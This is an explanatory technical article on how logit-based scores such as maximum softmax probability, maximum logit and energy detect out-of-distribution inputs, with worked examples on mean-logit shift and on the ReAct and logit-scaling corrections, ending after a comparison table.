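# Logit-based out-of-distribution detection: how bounding logits and making them uniform affects it

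## How a classifier's logits are used to detect unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model does not come from the distribution the model was trained on. The most common setting is image classification. For example, a network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle may receive a photograph of a house number after deployment. None of the ten classes is right, but the network has to output one of them, and it may do so with very high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and determines whether its output should be relied on.

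A detector computes a single number, the score S(x), for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) give the usual rule: accept x as in-distribution (ID) if S(x) ≥ λ, and reject it as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. They count an input as OOD only when its true class is missing from the training classes, so a blurred photograph of an animal from one of those classes still counts as ID. Developers normally have only ID data for setting the threshold, because they can't collect in advance the unfamiliar inputs a deployed system will receive.

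The scores that need the least extra computation use numbers the classifier already computes. Engineers can apply them to a trained network without changing its weights, and methods that work this way are called post-hoc.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

The last layer of a classifier with C classes outputs C real numbers, one per class. These are the logits, written z = (z_1, ..., z_C), and each can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

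p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For an example whose true class is y, the loss is −log p_y, which the softmax formula lets us rewrite as

−log p_y = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y

A classifier with four classes might output the logits z = (5, 1, 0, 0). The exponentials are 148.41, 2.72, 1 and 1, which sum to 153.13, so the probabilities are about 0.969, 0.018, 0.007 and 0.007. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.03. If the second is correct, the loss is 4.03, and training will push the second logit up and the first one down.

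### Three scores from the same logits

The oldest of the three common scores is the maximum softmax probability, the largest p_i. The rationale, as *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) puts it, is that a classifier should be confident about the true class of a familiar input and less confident about every class when the input is unfamiliar. The maximum logit score skips the softmax and takes the largest z_i, on the assumption that an unfamiliar input does not strongly activate any class output. The negative energy score uses all the logits:

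−E(x) = log Σ_j exp(z_j)

For all three, a higher value indicates that the input is more like the training data. The table gives their values for the logits above and for a second vector in which the other three logits are much closer to the largest.

| Score | z = (5, 1, 0, 0) | z = (5, 4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.969 | 0.475 |
| Maximum logit | 5 | 5 |
| Negative energy | 5.03 | 5.74 |

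The second vector has a lower softmax score than the first, the same maximum logit and a higher negative energy. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* by showing that the logarithm of the top softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy. Here, 5 − 5.03 = −0.03, which is log 0.969. Large logits on the other classes therefore make an input look less familiar under softmax and more familiar under energy, but don't affect the maximum logit score.

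Negative energy is at least as large as the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most log C, where C is the number of classes. The difference can be up to 1.4 for four classes and 6.9 for a thousand, so many moderate logits together can noticeably change the energy when there are many classes. Unlike a probability, negative energy has no upper or lower limit.

### Where the energy score came from

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took the score from energy-based models, a family of models that assign each configuration of variables a single number, its energy, with lower energies for configurations that occur in the data. The Gibbs distribution, borrowed from physics, converts energies into probabilities. For a label y given an input x,

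p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / exp(−E(x)/T)

where T is a temperature and the denominator sums the numerator over all labels. If we set E(x, y) = −z_y, this is exactly the softmax with its logits divided by T. The denominator then fixes the energy of the input alone, E(x) = −T log Σ_j exp(z_j/T), which physicists call the free energy. Any softmax classifier thus supplies an energy for free. Liu and colleagues tried temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and found that higher ones made the two kinds of input harder to tell apart, so they kept T = 1 and the score has no parameter to tune.

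Two arguments suggest that familiar inputs should have a high negative energy. The first is based on the gradient of the loss. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. The log-sum-exp is a smooth approximation of the largest logit, which on training data usually belongs to the correct class, so training should tend to raise the negative energy of familiar inputs. The second argument is that if inputs also followed a Gibbs distribution, their density p(x) would be proportional to exp(−E(x)), and ranking them by negative energy would rank them by how likely they are to occur.

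The paper concludes from this that energy is "provably aligned" with the density of the inputs, but this claim is stronger than the derivation supports. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the difference between the negative energy and the correct logit. Minimising that difference trains the network to estimate p(y | x), and no term in the loss fits the level of the energy to any density over x.

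Liu and colleagues' argument against softmax confidence does not depend on the density claim. The log of the softmax confidence is the maximum logit minus the negative energy. They observed that both quantities tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the evidence. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had nearly equal softmax confidences for a CIFAR-10 image (1.0) and a house number from the SVHN dataset (0.99), but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

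### Thresholds and error rates

Two images are too few to evaluate a score, so researchers measure it over whole test sets. Suppose we have negative energies for 20 ID images and 10 OOD images. The four lowest ID scores are 4.2, 6.0, 6.8 and 7.5, and the other sixteen all exceed 8. The OOD scores are 2.1, 3.0, 3.8, 4.4, 4.9, 5.3, 5.7, 6.4, 7.1 and 8.0. A detector that accepts scores of 6.0 or higher accepts 19 of the 20 ID images (95%) and three of the 10 OOD images. Its false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate (FPR95) is therefore 30%, and lower is better. This detector would reject the input with logits (5, 1, 0, 0), whose negative energy is 5.03, despite its softmax confidence of 0.969.

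AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is computed without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The example has 20 × 10 = 200 such pairs, and the ID image scores higher in 187 of them, so the AUROC is 93.5%.

Either measure can change while the other stays the same, because FPR95 depends on a single threshold and AUROC depends on the whole ranking. If the three lowest OOD scores in the example all rose to 5, FPR95 would stay at 30% and AUROC would drop to 92%.

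The energy score became popular because of a result from Liu and colleagues, who trained a WideResNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it against six OOD image sets. Replacing softmax confidence with energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, and FPR95 fell on all six sets. Average AUROC rose by less than one point, from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on two sets, from 88.50% to 85.22% on Textures, a collection of surface patterns, and from 91.89% to 90.96% on SVHN, a collection of house number images. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, energy reduced FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60%. The existing Mahalanobis score, which measures distances between internal features, reached 54.04% there, although it had settings to tune and energy had none. Liu and colleagues also used outlier images to train networks to widen the energy gap, which produced much larger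 gains.

### Near and far test sets

Results also depend on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. Near-OOD sets resemble the training data in appearance or meaning, and far-OOD sets do not. For the classifier of apple-leaf diseases in Shah's *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), photographs of flowers are near-OOD and photographs of cars are far-OOD. For networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, most evaluations use SSB-Hard and NINCO as near sets and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far sets. Krumpl and colleagues also test on an "extreme" group, with images such as handwritten digits, and on synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor. In their experiments, the group a test set belonged to explained 34% of the variance in AUROC, more than any other factor.

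Far sets resemble the training data less than near sets do, but they are not always easier to detect. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) tested the energy score on a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC was 79.2% against CIFAR-10, a near set, but only 73.1% against handwritten digits, a far set. Shah's leaf classifier identified diseases with 93% balanced accuracy, yet its AUROC for separating leaves from cars was only 51.6% with the energy score and 48.2% with softmax confidence, where chance is 50%. Against flowers, both scores fell below chance, which means that flowers tended to score as more familiar than leaves.

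Test sets can also contain errors. If a supposed OOD set includes pictures of known classes, a detector that correctly accepts them gets a worse FPR95. ImageNet's validation set has the opposite error, since some of its images show objects from none of the 1,000 classes. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) verified 655 such images, which make a very hard near-OOD set. With EVA02-L, a large and accurate classifier, the best of 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 1.2% on a set of plant photographs, 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on these 655 images. They put the sampling error from using so few images at under four points either way, far too little to explain the difference.

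### How energy compares with other scores now

Energy has since lost its general advantage over softmax confidence. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, ran the three logit scores on four ImageNet classifiers. ResNet-50 and RegNet are convolutional networks; ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The table shows AUROC in per cent, averaged first within the near and far groups and then across the two. (Their FPR figures treat OOD as the positive class and are not comparable with FPR95 as defined above.)

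| Classifier | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.63 | 83.02 | 82.68 |
| RegNet | 87.13 | 91.86 | 92.09 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.78 | 75.92 | 70.70 |
| Swin-T | 81.53 | 80.23 | 77.27 |

Energy beats softmax by two to five points on the convolutional networks. On the transformers, softmax beats the maximum logit, which beats energy. On ViT-B/16, energy trails softmax by nine points, averaging 62.4% against 73.5% on the near sets, which are harder, and 79.0% against 86.0% on the far sets.

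Whether a model is a convolutional network or a transformer does not reliably predict whether energy or softmax will work better. Shijo and colleagues found that each of the three scores had the lowest FPR95 on one of the models they compared: softmax on ResNet-50d (77.8%, against 86.1% for energy), energy on MobileNetV3 (64.3%, against 75.0% for softmax) and the maximum logit on a Swin transformer (47.9%, with energy less than a point behind). Gursoy and Mansard, by contrast, found energy ahead on ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-50d. Shijo and colleagues attribute the variation to the logits of the classes the model doesn't predict, which are higher for familiar inputs on some models and lower on others. A formula that always adds these logits, or always subtracts them, will therefore be wrong for some models.

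Whether energy or softmax scores rank higher can also depend on the metric. On a ViT-B/16, Yang and colleagues found energy slightly behind softmax by AUROC (79.3% to 79.9%) but well ahead by FPR95 (60.7% to 68.2%), where lower is better. Their Swin-B results show the same split. A report that energy "fails on transformers" is therefore incomplete without the metric. Gursoy and Mansard measured an AUROC gap of nine points on ViT-B/16, much larger than Yang and colleagues' 0.6, though the two teams used different test sets.

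Plain energy rarely ranks first when more methods are compared. In Gursoy and Mansard's comparison, the best method on ResNet-50 was SCALE, which rescales internal activations before computing energy; on RegNet it was GEN, a generalised entropy of the softmax probabilities; and on both transformers it was CADRef, which compares features with class averages. On the 655 mislabelled ImageNet images, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that a Mahalanobis-type score had the best FPR95 on six of eight classifiers, and energy on none. Energy did better in *Open Horizons* (2025), with the highest AUROC on ResNet-50 (64.64%) and ConvNeXt-Tiny (70.64%) and the second highest on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. The distance-based scores did poorly on the first two networks and well only with CLIP's features.

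Yang and colleagues argue that all logit scores are limited because logits omit some of the information in the network's internal features. A linear last layer computes each logit by projecting the features onto that class's weight vector. An unfamiliar input whose features project strongly onto a class's weight vector gets confident logits, whatever else the features contain, and no function of the logits can recover the rest. Their method, CORE, combines energy with a second score for the part of the features at right angles to the predicted class's weight vector. It raised average AUROC over five settings from 80.6% for energy alone to 84.9%. Much of energy's present use is as a component of other methods, including CORE as well as SCALE and similar methods, which compute it as their last step.

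The most controlled evidence on why detector rankings change comes from Krumpl and colleagues, who ran 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture (ResNet-50), all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. No detector was best on every network. The pairing of detector and network accounted for 21% of the variance in AUROC, far more than either did alone. This is partly because of what the scores measure. Softmax confidence separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but the AUROC was only 67.7% for misclassified ID images, so the score depends partly on whether the classifier is right.

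The training recipes that most improved accuracy often made detection worse. Training on blended images (MixUp) or on images with patches pasted in from others (CutMix) compressed the networks' features and narrowed the spread of their maximum logits, so the values for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped more. Two ResNet-50s with the same layers and similar accuracy can thus produce logits on different scales, which affects any detection score computed directly from them.

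## Why the energy score has no fixed zero and no limits

An energy threshold is useful only if the overall level of the logits differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Part of that level can change without changing any predicted probability, and the cross-entropy loss does not directly constrain it. We can isolate this part by splitting the logit vector into two components.

### The mean logit and the remainder

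Let m be the average of an input's C logits, and let u be what remains after we subtract m from each of them. Writing **1** for the vector of C ones,

z = m·**1** + u, with Σ_i u_i = 0

The mean logit cancels from the softmax, because exp(m) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator:

p_i = exp(m + u_i) / Σ_j exp(m + u_j) = exp(u_i) / Σ_j exp(u_j)

In the negative energy it comes out as a separate term:

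−E = log Σ_j exp(m + u_j) = m + log Σ_j exp(u_j)

The squared length of the logit vector also splits in two, because the cross term 2m·Σ_i u_i is zero:

‖z‖² = C·m² + ‖u‖²

A logit shift adds the same constant to every logit. It changes m and the negative energy by that constant but doesn't change u, so every probability stays the same. The table shows the decomposition for the two logit vectors from the previous section and for a shifted copy of the first.

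| Logits z | Mean logit m | log Σ_j exp(u_j) | Negative energy | Maximum softmax probability | Length of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 3.53 | 5.03 | 0.969 | 5.10 |
| (2, −2, −3, −3) | −1.5 | 3.53 | 2.03 | 0.969 | 5.10 |
| (5, 4, 4, 4) | 4.25 | 1.49 | 5.74 | 0.475 | 8.54 |

Shifting (5, 1, 0, 0) by −3 gives (2, −2, −3, −3). The classifier makes the same prediction with the same confidence for both, but a detector with a threshold of 4 accepts the first and rejects the second. The two vectors also have the same length, because the shift changes m from 1.5 to −1.5 and the length depends on m only through m². Limiting the length therefore limits the size of m but does not determine its sign.

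The decomposition also explains why (5, 4, 4, 4) has the highest negative energy despite its low confidence. Its mean logit contributes 4.25 and its remainder only 1.49. The remainders alone would rank it below (5, 1, 0, 0), as softmax confidence does.

The remainder's contribution can be computed from the probabilities. Since log p_i = u_i − log Σ_j exp(u_j), and the entries of u average to zero, averaging over the classes gives

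−E = m − (1/C) Σ_i log p_i

The mean logit m is thus the only information in the energy that the full set of probabilities lacks. Energy can still outperform the maximum softmax probability even when m contributes nothing, because the maximum uses only one of the C probabilities and saturates near 1. In Liu and colleagues' example of a CIFAR-10 image and a house number, the confidences were almost equal but the negative energies differed by about 4. Suppose two inputs to a ten-class network have the same mean logit and confidences of 0.99999 and 0.99, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine classes. Their negative energies differ by 6.2, more than the gap between the two images. Liu and colleagues' example therefore shows that energy keeps information that a saturated confidence loses, but not that the mean logits differed.

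The energy has no limits because the mean logit m has none. The remainder, log Σ_j exp(u_j), has no upper limit either, but it does have a lower one. The entries of u average to zero, so the average of exp(u_j) is at least 1 and the remainder is at least log C, which is 1.39 for four classes. Negative energy can therefore fall below log C only when m is negative.

The lack of a fixed zero has two consequences. Adding the same constant to the logits of every input, for example through the biases of the last layer, shifts all energies equally. Detection does not suffer, because the ranking of inputs stays the same and a threshold set on ID data shifts by the same amount, but energies from two networks are not comparable. When Liu and colleagues trained a network only to keep the difference between ID and outlier energies above a margin, the difference could be stable, but the energy values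 did not settle. The second, more serious consequence arises when m varies from input to input, because this changes the ranking.

Softmax confidence avoids the problem, because its logarithm is the maximum logit minus the negative energy, and m cancels from that difference.

### How training affects the mean logit

For an example with true class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit i is p_i − 1 if i = y, and p_i otherwise. The probabilities sum to one, so the gradient sums to zero. For the logits (5, 1, 0, 0) with the second class correct, the gradient is (0.9692, −0.9822, 0.0065, 0.0065). A gradient step applied directly to these logits would lower the first, raise the second and leave their average unchanged. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss, so the loss has no slope or curvature in that direction.

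This qualifies the argument that training raises the negative energy of familiar inputs. If we could move one example's logits directly, a small gradient step would change its negative energy in proportion to p_y − Σ_i p_i². This is never negative when the correct class has the highest probability, so the energy argument holds for correctly classified examples. But the whole increase comes from u, and cross-entropy gives us no reason to expect a higher m for familiar inputs.

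Real training changes weights, which all inputs share. Suppose that the last layer is linear, with z_i = w_i·h + b_i, where h is the vector of features from the layer below and w_i and b_i are the weight vector and bias of class i. Averaging over the classes gives the mean logit of an input:

m = w̄·h + b̄

Here w̄ is the average class weight vector and b̄ the average bias. For one example, the gradient with respect to w_i is the logit gradient times h, so the gradients for all classes add up to zero times h. The same is true of a batch, since a sum of zeros is zero. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient from each w_i, and so the sum of the class weight vectors never changes:

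Σ_i w_i (after a step) = Σ_i w_i (before it)

With weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the sum is no longer conserved. For learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies the sum by 1 − ηλ, so it decays exponentially towards zero regardless of the data.

In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derive both results from the fact that a shift leaves the softmax unchanged. They tested the prediction on VGG-16, a convolutional network, trained on Tiny ImageNet with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches. The measured weight sums followed the predicted exponential curves almost exactly, and converged faster with stronger decay. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.005, values from one of their experiments, the formula gives a drop in the sum by a factor of e (about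 2.7) roughly every 2,000 steps. Momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step, does not change the outcome at ordinary settings. At a very high setting of 0.99, the sum oscillated on its way to zero, as their equations predicted.

Even when the weight sum is conserved, m can vary, because it depends on the features h whenever w̄ is not zero, and h changes during training and differs between inputs. After enough weight decay, w̄ is close to zero and m is close to b̄ for every input, including out-of-distribution ones. Logit shifts between inputs should then be small, and the energy is almost a function of the probabilities alone. Any advantage of energy over softmax confidence would then have to come from the probabilities other than the largest.

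Adam, another widely used optimiser, removes this guarantee. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient, so updates that would have cancelled no longer do. In this example, the gradient above is also the gradient of the four biases. On its first step, Adam moves each bias by about the learning rate η in the direction opposite to its gradient, however small that gradient is. The second bias rises by η and the other three fall by η, so the average bias falls by η/2, whereas gradient descent would have left it unchanged.

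The effect can be large. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, measured it in language models, whose last layer has a weight vector for each of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They trained models of three sizes on three amounts of text. Under Adam, the length of the mean weight vector was 0.63 to 0.82 times the average length of the individual vectors, and for each model size this ratio rose with the amount of text. Their modified optimiser restores the cancellation by using the same divisor for all tokens, and with it the ratio was 0.01 to 0.03.

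These figures probably overstate the drift in an image classifier. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trace the drift to differences between tokens in typical gradient size, which grows with how often a token occurs. Word frequencies differ by orders of magnitude, while many image datasets have equally common classes. The experiments did not involve OOD detection, but they show that the size of w̄ depends on the optimiser, so a finding about logit shift in one network may not hold for another with the same architecture.

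There is indirect evidence that m is related to familiarity in some image classifiers. Shijo and colleagues found that the logits of the classes a model does not predict are higher for familiar inputs on some models and lower on others. If m were constant, a higher top logit would lower the average of the other logits. So if their finding extends to the average of all the other logits, m must be higher for familiar inputs on models where both that average and the top logit are higher. Measuring m directly on ID and OOD inputs would be a better test and only requires averaging logits the detector already has.

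### Logits far from the training data

Energies can become extreme either because the logits shift or because they grow as inputs move away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) analysed this growth in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, for networks built from linear layers and ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero.

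Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate:

z_k(αx) = α·s_k + a_k

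The slope s_k and the constant a_k depend on the region, and the slope also depends on the direction of x. The logit of the class with the largest slope exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have the same linear part in any region, which should practically always be true of a trained network. Dividing the logits by a temperature does not stop the probability from approaching 1, because the same class still has the largest slope.

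Softmax confidence cannot identify these inputs as unfamiliar, but energy sometimes can, so Hein and colleagues go too far in concluding that no technique that works on the classifier's output can do so. For large α, the negative energy is approximately α times the largest slope, so the sign of that slope determines whether it rises or falls as α grows. If the slopes are (−1, −2, −3, −3) and the constants are zero, then α = 10 gives the logits (−10, −20, −30, −30). The confidence is 0.99995, but the negative energy is −10, low enough for any reasonable threshold to reject the input. If the slopes are instead (2, −1, −0.5, −0.5), the negative energy at α = 10 is 20, and it keeps rising as the input moves further away.

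The mean logit determines whether the first outcome is possible. If m stays constant along the ray, the slopes sum to zero. Because they cannot all be equal, the largest is positive and the negative energy goes to plus infinity. SGD with weight decay leads to class weight vectors that sum to zero, and a network with such vectors gives energy scores that keep rising with distance in almost every direction. Energy can flag a distant input only if m falls fast enough to outweigh the growth of u.

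The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Image pixels have a fixed range, so it does not apply directly to images, as the paper notes. Not every classifier behaves this way, either. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of functions that are centred on the training examples and fade with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that the network's probabilities become nearly uniform far from the data. All its logits approach zero there, so its negative energy approaches log C. This gives the score a fixed baseline that it lacks in a ReLU network.

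### Is a shift noise or evidence?

Researchers disagree about whether variation in the mean logit, m, harms detection or helps it. It can do either, depending on how much m differs between ID and OOD inputs compared with how much it varies within each group. Suppose that log Σ_j exp(u_j) is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and averages 4 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. Used alone as a score, it has an AUROC of 92%. Adding an independent m with a standard deviation of 2 and the same average in both groups gives the energy an AUROC of only 74%. If m is instead 3 lower on average for OOD inputs, the AUROC rises to 94%. In this example, m has to average about 2.5 lower for OOD inputs before including it improves the AUROC.

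The view that shift is noise comes from work on graphs, such as citation networks in which each node is a paper. A graph neural network classifies each node using its neighbours' features. GNNSafe, an energy-based detector for such networks, repeatedly mixes each node's score with the average of its neighbours' scores, which is called score propagation. In *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue that this step spreads extreme values. Suppose a node and two of its neighbours each have a negative energy of 5, while a third neighbour has −25. The neighbours' average is −5, and mixing in equal parts lowers the node's score to 0. Yang, Liang and colleagues call the energy's lack of limits the root cause of such extremes and logit shift their direct cause. Their method, NODESAFE, adds training penalties on unequal logit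 lengths and unequal logit sums (the sum is C·m).

The experiments only partly support this diagnosis. On the Cora citation network, average AUROC was 94.4% with both penalties and 92.6% when Yang, Liang and colleagues removed the penalty on sums. On Twitch, where the ID and OOD nodes come from separate social networks, removing it lowered average AUROC from 90.0% to 86.2%. Reducing variation in m therefore helped when the lengths were also penalised. But on Cora the sum penalty alone gave only 69.3%, far below the 91.3% that GNNSafe averages without any penalty. If shift were the main source of error, equalising the sums should have helped by itself. The plots in the paper's main text show distributions of the whole energy score, which combines m and u, so we cannot tell from them which of the two produced the extreme values.

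*A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (Xu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite view. Its network, DSS-GNN, represents each node's logits as a fixed vector plus terms that vary with a random number, and it computes the energy from the fixed vector. This vector, which the paper calls the "mean logit", is an average over the random number and has one entry per class. The paper proves the shift identity given above and draws a practical conclusion from it. An unfamiliar node may provide weaker evidence for every class, which lowers all its logits together. This drop changes the energy but cancels out of softmax confidence, entropy and every other function of the probabilities.

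The identity is certain, but it does not show that unfamiliar nodes cause such a drop. Xu and colleagues' main evidence is a comparison with GNNSafe++, a version of GNNSafe trained on outliers. Their hybrid model, which adds DSS-GNN to a standard graph network, raised AUROC from 90.6% to 94.3% on Cora nodes with artificially altered connections, and cut FPR95 on Twitch from 33.6% to 22.4%. Because both detectors use the propagated energy score, these gains come from the change of network and do not show what the mean logit contributes.

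An ablation in the same paper varies the chaos order, the number of random terms in the representation. AUROC on the altered Cora graph was 91.0%, 91.2%, 90.9% and 90.8% for orders zero to three. This confirms that detection does not depend on the random terms, as expected when the score is computed only from the fixed vector. The ablation does not isolate the effect of the shift, because the fixed vector contains both m and u at every order. Isolating it would require scoring the same nodes with m alone, with log Σ_j exp(u_j) alone and with their sum.

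The models in these comparisons are also poor evidence of a natural drop in the logits. Xu and colleagues trained the hybrid with Adam, which lets the weight sum drift, and with a penalty that pushes the negative energy of outlier examples below a margin. The gradient of the negative energy with respect to the logits is the vector of probabilities, which sums to one, so this penalty acts directly on m. The hybrid may therefore have learned from the outliers to lower all its logits together. DSS-GNN without the added standard network classified Twitch nodes about as accurately as the hybrid (68.4% against 70.5%), but its energy did not separate familiar nodes from unfamiliar ones.

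## Correcting logits at test time without retraining

Developers who cannot retrain a classifier can still change its logits before computing a detection score. The last layer computes z = Wh + b from the features h, so a correction can alter the features, rescale the logits, subtract something from them, or score only one of their factors. The classifier's predictions can stay the same because it can still use the original logits to choose a class.

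### Clipping large features

Sun, Guo and Li (2021) compared the features of ID and OOD images in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For ID images, the average value was nearly the same for every feature. OOD images produced very large values in a few features, which can raise the logits. Their method, *ReAct*, replaces each feature h_k with min(h_k, c) and then computes the logits and the energy as usual. The cutoff c is a percentile of the feature values on ID data, usually the 90th.

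Suppose a class has the weights (1, 1, 1) and no bias. A familiar input with features (0.8, 0.9, 0.7) gets a logit of 2.4, and an unfamiliar one with features (0.2, 3.0, 0.1) gets 3.3. Clipping the features at c = 1 leaves the first logit at 2.4 and cuts the second to 1.3.

Features that have passed through a ReLU are never negative, so clipping confines each of them to the range from 0 to c. Every logit then has a lower and an upper limit:

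b_i + c·(sum of class i's negative weights) ≤ z_i ≤ b_i + c·(sum of class i's positive weights)

ReAct therefore stops the unlimited growth that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, but the limits do not seem to be why detection improves. The table shows Sun and colleagues' results for the ResNet-50 at different cutoffs, in per cent, averaged over four OOD sets: iNaturalist, Textures, and the scene collections SUN and Places.

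| Percentile | Cutoff c | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 80th | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10th | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

Lowering the clipping threshold c from 1.00 to 0.50 halves the maximum distance between each logit and its bias, but FPR95 more than doubles. Clipping helps only while it removes more from OOD inputs than from in-distribution ones. Sun and colleagues chose the 90th percentile for c using images of random noise, because a developer would not have real OOD images.

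The theoretical model explains why moderate clipping lowers OOD features more than in-distribution ones. It treats each feature as a normal variable with negative values set to zero, and gives OOD features a larger spread and a longer upper tail. If the normal variable is centred at 0.5, clipping at 1 lowers the feature's mean by 0.04 when the standard deviation is 0.5, and by 0.20 when it is 1.

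The next step in the argument, from features to logits, requires each class's weights to have a positive sum. Sun and colleagues note that adding a positive constant a to every weight can ensure this without changing any probability. However, it also adds a·Σ_k h_k to every logit, which changes the energy by an amount that differs between inputs. Without such a constant, the condition cannot hold in a network whose class weight vectors sum to zero, as they do after enough training with SGD and weight decay. Sun and colleagues report that adding the constant and then clipping helps detection, which suggests that a shift shared by all logits can be useful evidence when it comes from clipped features.

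ReAct does not depend on such a shift, because it also improves softmax confidence, which does not depend on the mean logit. On ImageNet, it cut the FPR95 of softmax confidence from 66.95% to 58.28%, much less than the 27-point reduction for energy. The reductions for energy were also smaller than on ImageNet for ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-100 (71.93% to 59.61%) and CIFAR-10 (35.60% to 32.91%).

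The large feature values may come from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using averages and variances stored during training. These statistics do not match those of unfamiliar images. When Sun and colleagues recomputed them on a batch of iNaturalist images, the large values disappeared and the AUROC of energy rose from 89.95% to 99.59%, compared with 96.22% for ReAct. A deployed detector cannot do this, because it would need a batch of images already known to be OOD. The mismatch also does not fully explain the problem, because networks with group or weight normalisation, which do not store such averages, had similarly irregular features on unfamiliar images. ReAct cut the FPR95 of these networks by 15 and 24 points.

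### Scaling the logits of each input

Logit scaling (LTS) uses the same large feature values but does not clip them. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compute a factor for each input from its features:

S(x) = (sum of all features / sum of the largest 5% of features)²

The method multiplies every logit by a factor S(x) and computes the energy of the result. S(x) depends on how much the sum of all the features exceeds the sum of the largest ones. If a few features dominate, as they often do for unfamiliar inputs, the two sums are close and S(x) is small.

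Suppose two inputs both have the logits (5, 1, 0, 0), and each input's features add up to 100. The largest 5% of the features contribute 25 for the first input and 50 for the second, so S is 16 for the first and 4 for the second. Scaling raises the negative energy from 5.03 for both inputs to 80 for the first and 20 for the second.

LTS thus does the opposite of bounding the logits. With non-negative features, S is at least 1, so scaling can only increase their magnitude. Scaling also makes the ranking of inputs depend on any constant added to all the logits. Subtracting 6 from every logit of every input would not change any probability or the ranking by plain energy. In the example, however, the logits would become (−1, −5, −6, −6), and scaling would give negative energies of −16 and −4, so the input with the more familiar features would have the lower score. This reversal requires the largest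 logit to be negative, which cannot happen if the mean logit is zero, but training does not guarantee a zero mean.

On the ImageNet ResNet-50 and the same four OOD sets, LTS had an FPR95 of 19.92%, against 31.43% for ReAct and 58.41% for plain energy. On MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, LTS had 32.65%, against 45.02% for ReAct and 62.39% for energy. Djurisic and colleagues also combined LTS with ReAct, computing S first and then clipping the features. The combination had an FPR95 of 19.74% on ResNet-50 and 33.57% on MobileNetV2, so clipping adds almost nothing on these networks once S accounts for the concentration of the features.

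LTS works less well on transformers, whose last-layer features can be negative. The sum of all features can then be smaller than the sum of the largest 5%, so S no longer measures concentration. Djurisic and colleagues therefore set negative features to zero before computing S, but false positive rates were still higher than on convolutional networks.

### ReAct and LTS in recent comparisons

These large gains have not carried over to a wider range of networks. In 2025, Shijo and colleagues tested both methods on six ImageNet classifiers. The table shows FPR95 as a percentage, averaged over six OOD sets.

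| Classifier | Negative energy | ReAct | LTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 86.1 | 90.0 | 87.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 64.3 | 63.8 | 63.0 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 63.7 | 86.1 | 66.0 |
| Vision transformer | 40.9 | 37.7 | 40.2 |
| Swin transformer | 48.7 | 46.3 | 47.4 |
| Eva | 34.8 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| Average | 56.4 | 59.5 | 56.6 |

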